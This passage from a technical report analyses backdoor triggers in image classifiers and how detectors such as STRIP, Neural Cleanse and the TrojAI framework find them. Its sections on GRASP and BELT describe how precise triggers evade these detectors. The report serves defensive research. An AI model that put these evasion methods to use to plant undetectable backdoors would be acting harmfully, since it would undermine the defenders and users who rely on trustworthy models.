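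Images with a working trigger had lower entropy than clean ones, and the difference was clearest with mild noise. Adding a pattern the network had never been trained on did not lower entropy. Entropy also fell as the backdoor's accuracy rose, with a correlation of −0.77 across 17 CIFAR-10 cases and −0.58 across 79 cases on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of clothing pictures. Entropy therefore accounts for roughly 60% of the variation in accuracy on CIFAR-10 and a third on Fashion-MNIST. The CIFAR-10 networks were deliberately undertrained, to about 60% clean accuracy. Clean images probably lie closer to the boundaries between labels in such a network, which would exaggerate the difference in entropy between clean and triggered images.

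Smoothness can occur without a planted backdoor. Grosse and colleagues used Neural Cleanse, which tries to reconstruct triggers, to generate patterns for both clean and backdoored networks. Every pattern caused the network to assign its target label to all the images, and an entropy-based statistical test classified every pattern as a backdoor trigger, although none had been in the training data. The results were inconclusive for universal adversarial perturbations, which cause mistakes on many images but need not lead to the same label each time. On Fashion-MNIST the test barely distinguished them from clean images, and on CIFAR-10 they differed from clean images in the opposite direction from triggers.

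Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the TrojAI final report, describe how models often learn misleading shortcuts from honest data, such as associating cows with grass. An attacker can sometimes exploit these "natural Trojans" like planted triggers. A detector that finds a small pattern with a strong, stable effect may therefore have found a real weakness but not an attack.

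### Tests on single inputs

Robustness can also reveal a trigger when an input containing it reaches the model. STRIP is a defence that checks each incoming input by blending it with several clean images and measuring the entropy of the resulting labels. Blending a photograph of a cat with a truck, a ship and a bird in turn should produce varied labels. If the label stays the same, something in the input is overriding everything else, and STRIP treats it as a trigger. In this report's notation, STRIP relies on *R_x* being high when *S* blends the input with a random clean image.

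TeCo similarly applies controlled corruptions to an input and checks how consistent the model's prediction stays. Abbasi and colleagues note that such tests add delay and produce false alarms, and that triggers adapted to each input or built to survive transformations can evade them.

A low *R* under STRIP's alterations means that the trigger is likely to evade detection by STRIP. But it also means that a defender who used those alterations as preprocessing would often stop the trigger from working. Testers should therefore say what a measurement is for.

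### The TrojAI analysis of robust inputs

Reese and colleagues give a more general argument that does not depend on Gaussian noise. They compare two probability distributions over inputs and labels, one for the model's normal task and one for the task with the backdoor. They use the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to the same event. The larger the distance, the easier the backdoor should be to detect.

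Let *G* be the set of ordinary inputs on which the trigger works and *A(G)* the same inputs with the trigger added. Four quantities control the distance:

- Pr(*G*), the probability that an ordinary input belongs to *G*.
- κ = Pr(*G*)/Pr(*A(G)*), which is large if triggered inputs hardly ever occur naturally.
- β, the weight of triggered inputs in the backdoor task, relative to Pr(*G*).
- *D*, the difference between the outputs of the two tasks on triggered inputs.

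When κβ is at least 1, the distance *d* satisfies

$$\left(\frac{\beta}{Z}-\frac{1-D}{\kappa}\right)\Pr(G)\;\le\; d\;\le\;\frac{\beta}{Z}\Pr(G), \qquad Z = 1-\Pr(A(G))+\beta\Pr(G)$$

If triggered inputs never occur naturally, κ is infinite, the two limits meet, and

$$d=\frac{\beta\Pr(G)}{1+\beta\Pr(G)}$$

With β = 0.1, a trigger that works on 90% of inputs gives a distance of 0.083, and one that works on 45% gives 0.043. *Understanding Impacts of Task Similarity on Backdoor Attack and Detection* (2022), which uses the same framework, points out that an attacker can't just make β tiny, because that would make the backdoor harder to learn and lower the attack success rate.

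Reese and colleagues call an input robust if slightly different versions of the trigger also work on it. They argue that a more tolerant trigger has more robust inputs, which raises Pr(*G*) and therefore the distance. This step is less rigorous than the theorem, because a backdoor with a 100% success rate on exact copies of its trigger already works on every non-target input, so *G* can hardly grow, however tolerant the trigger becomes. Instead, a more tolerant trigger makes the backdoored model also behave abnormally on inputs with altered triggers. That could still increase the distance, but the theorem does not show by how much, and the analysis includes no measurements.

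In *Gradient Shaping*, Zhu, Tang and colleagues (2023) tested ten attacks on CIFAR-10. They searched for the smallest change to the trigger's pixels that stopped it from working, and called the average size of this change over many images the trigger's effective radius. Attacks with a larger radius were generally easier for Neural Cleanse to detect. A likely reason is that Neural Cleanse searches for a trigger in small steps that follow the model's gradients. This search easily finds a wide region around the true trigger but can step over a narrow one.

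The effective radius is a worst-case measure, so a trigger with a small radius could still have a high *R*. The ten attacks also differed in many ways besides their radius. Zhu and colleagues also changed the radius of a single attack, which provides stronger evidence.

### Robust backdoors outside the argument

Large triggers fall outside the condition on length. BATT, whose trigger is a rotation, changes almost every pixel in the image. Xiang and colleagues leave rotations and triggers made of physical objects to future work, and suggest that people or simpler detectors may spot very large triggers anyway. That is plausible for a bright patch, but a trigger's length does not determine how visible it is. Moving a sharp edge by one pixel can greatly change the values along it without anyone noticing. Visible triggers can also seem ordinary, as a pair of sunglasses does.

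The detector also assumes that the trigger sends every class to the same target. If an attack turns only trucks into deer, just one of the ten CIFAR-10 images the detector examines can show the effect, and the average for "deer" rises by at most 0.1. If each class has a different target, the increase spreads over all the labels and none dominates. Xiang and colleagues exclude attacks with several targets or triggers.

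Many of the alterations that defenders use also fall outside the proof. For any random alteration, the probability of an event can differ between altered copies of *x* and of *A(x)* by no more than the total variation distance between the two sets of copies:

$$\Pr_S\big[f(S(x))=t\big]\;\ge\;R_x-\mathrm{TV}\big(S(A(x)),\,S(x)\big)$$

Gaussian noise can make an ordinary image resemble a triggered one, so the distance is below 1 and may be small. Shifting an ordinary photograph never adds the square, so no shifted copy with the square matches one without it. The distance is then 1, and the inequality allows the left-hand side to be zero. The adaptive *BadNets* backdoors that defeated ShrinkPad therefore don't have to be detectable on ordinary images, however those images are shifted or shrunk. They may be detectable in other ways, but their robustness to shifts doesn't guarantee it.

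### Backdoors trained to be precise

Zhu and colleagues' method, GRASP, narrows the region around a trigger by poisoning the data in two ways. Some images carry the exact trigger and the target label, while others carry a noisy version of the trigger and their correct label. The model learns to respond to the exact trigger and ignore the noisy versions. With this change alone, existing attacks evaded Neural Cleanse and three other methods of reconstructing triggers, which suggests that the width of the region affects detection. The change also lowers *R* under the kind of noise used in training, but this doesn't matter to the attacker if no camera or defence produces such noise.

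Qiu, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *BELT*, use incomplete triggers instead of noisy ones. They mask a random 20% of the trigger and keep the correct label. They measure the result by exclusivity, which depends on the largest change to the trigger that still leaves it working. For pixel values between 0 and 1, a trigger with *N* pixels has

$$\text{Exclusivity} = 1-\left(\frac{\text{largest change that still works}}{\text{largest change possible}}\right)^{\sqrt{N}}$$

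BELT raised the exclusivity of a 6-by-6 *BadNets* patch on CIFAR-10 from 0% to 84.6%, while the attack success rate stayed at almost 100%. The exponent exaggerates this increase, since cutting the largest tolerated change by a tenth raises the exclusivity of a 36-pixel trigger from 0% to 47%. In a separate test, the largest tolerated change that Qiu and colleagues could find fell 14%, from 7.76 to 6.68. That figure describes only the most favourable change, whereas *R* measures the share of random changes that work.

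Even this modest narrowing defeated or weakened several detectors. Neural Cleanse no longer flagged the model. STRIP became ineffective because the entropies of triggered and clean images overlapped too much. The score of MNTD, which learns to tell clean models from backdoored ones, fell from 95.6% to 75.8%, where 50% is chance and 100% is perfect.

The backdoor still tolerated mild noise. When Qiu and colleagues added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 to the whole image, the success rate fell from 99.98% to 90.5%, while clean accuracy fell from 94.9% to 69.8%. The success rate of the ordinary *BadNets* backdoor tested by Li and colleagues did not fall at similar noise levels, so precision may have reduced robustness by a few points, although the networks and triggers were different. As a defense, this noise would still reduce clean accuracy far more than the attack's success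 rate.

These results count against the claim that every backdoor must be either fragile or detectable. STRIP blends whole images together, which alters the input much more than mild noise does and would ruin a classifier's accuracy if a defender applied it to every input. An attacker can therefore evade STRIP with a trigger that fails under blending but survives the alterations a working system actually applies. More generally, robustness exposes a trigger to a detector only if the trigger is robust to the alterations that detector uses.

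Qiu and colleagues tested robustness only with Gaussian noise, so their results don't show whether a trigger can tolerate shifts, resizing or compression when BELT is used. They also didn't test BELT against Xiang's detector. That detector's guarantee would be of little help with or without BELT, because the patch is so large. If the patch's 108 colour values typically differ from the image by 0.4, its length is about 4.2. With σ = 1 and a threshold of 0.6, the guarantee would then apply only if the trigger failed no more than about once in 200,000 noisy copies. The detector might still catch the backdoor without the guarantee, as it did with most of the *BadNets* patches.

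Precise triggers are harder to find, but they can still be found. ODSCAN, which detects backdoors in object-detection models, searches only for polygon-shaped patches. Reese and colleagues report that it could often reconstruct only a rough version of a precise trigger, which worked 50% to 70% of the time. Patches can also fool clean models more than half the time, so the success rate alone could not distinguish those patches from reconstructed triggers. Adding the model's confidence in each detected object helped, and ODSCAN reached an average accuracy of 94% on 594 models, compared with 61% for detectors adapted from image classification.

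To learn whether robustness exposes a particular backdoor, a tester should measure robustness and detection on the same models. The adaptive backdoors trained to test a randomised defence are already available for this. For each group of models, the tester can report *R* under the defence and the share that a detector flags, with the detector's threshold set on clean models to give a fixed rate of false alarms. If the detector most often flags the models with the highest *R*, the defender gains by using it alongside the randomised defence. If the detector misses those models, the defender has no reason to expect that an attacker who defeats the randomisation will be caught some other way.
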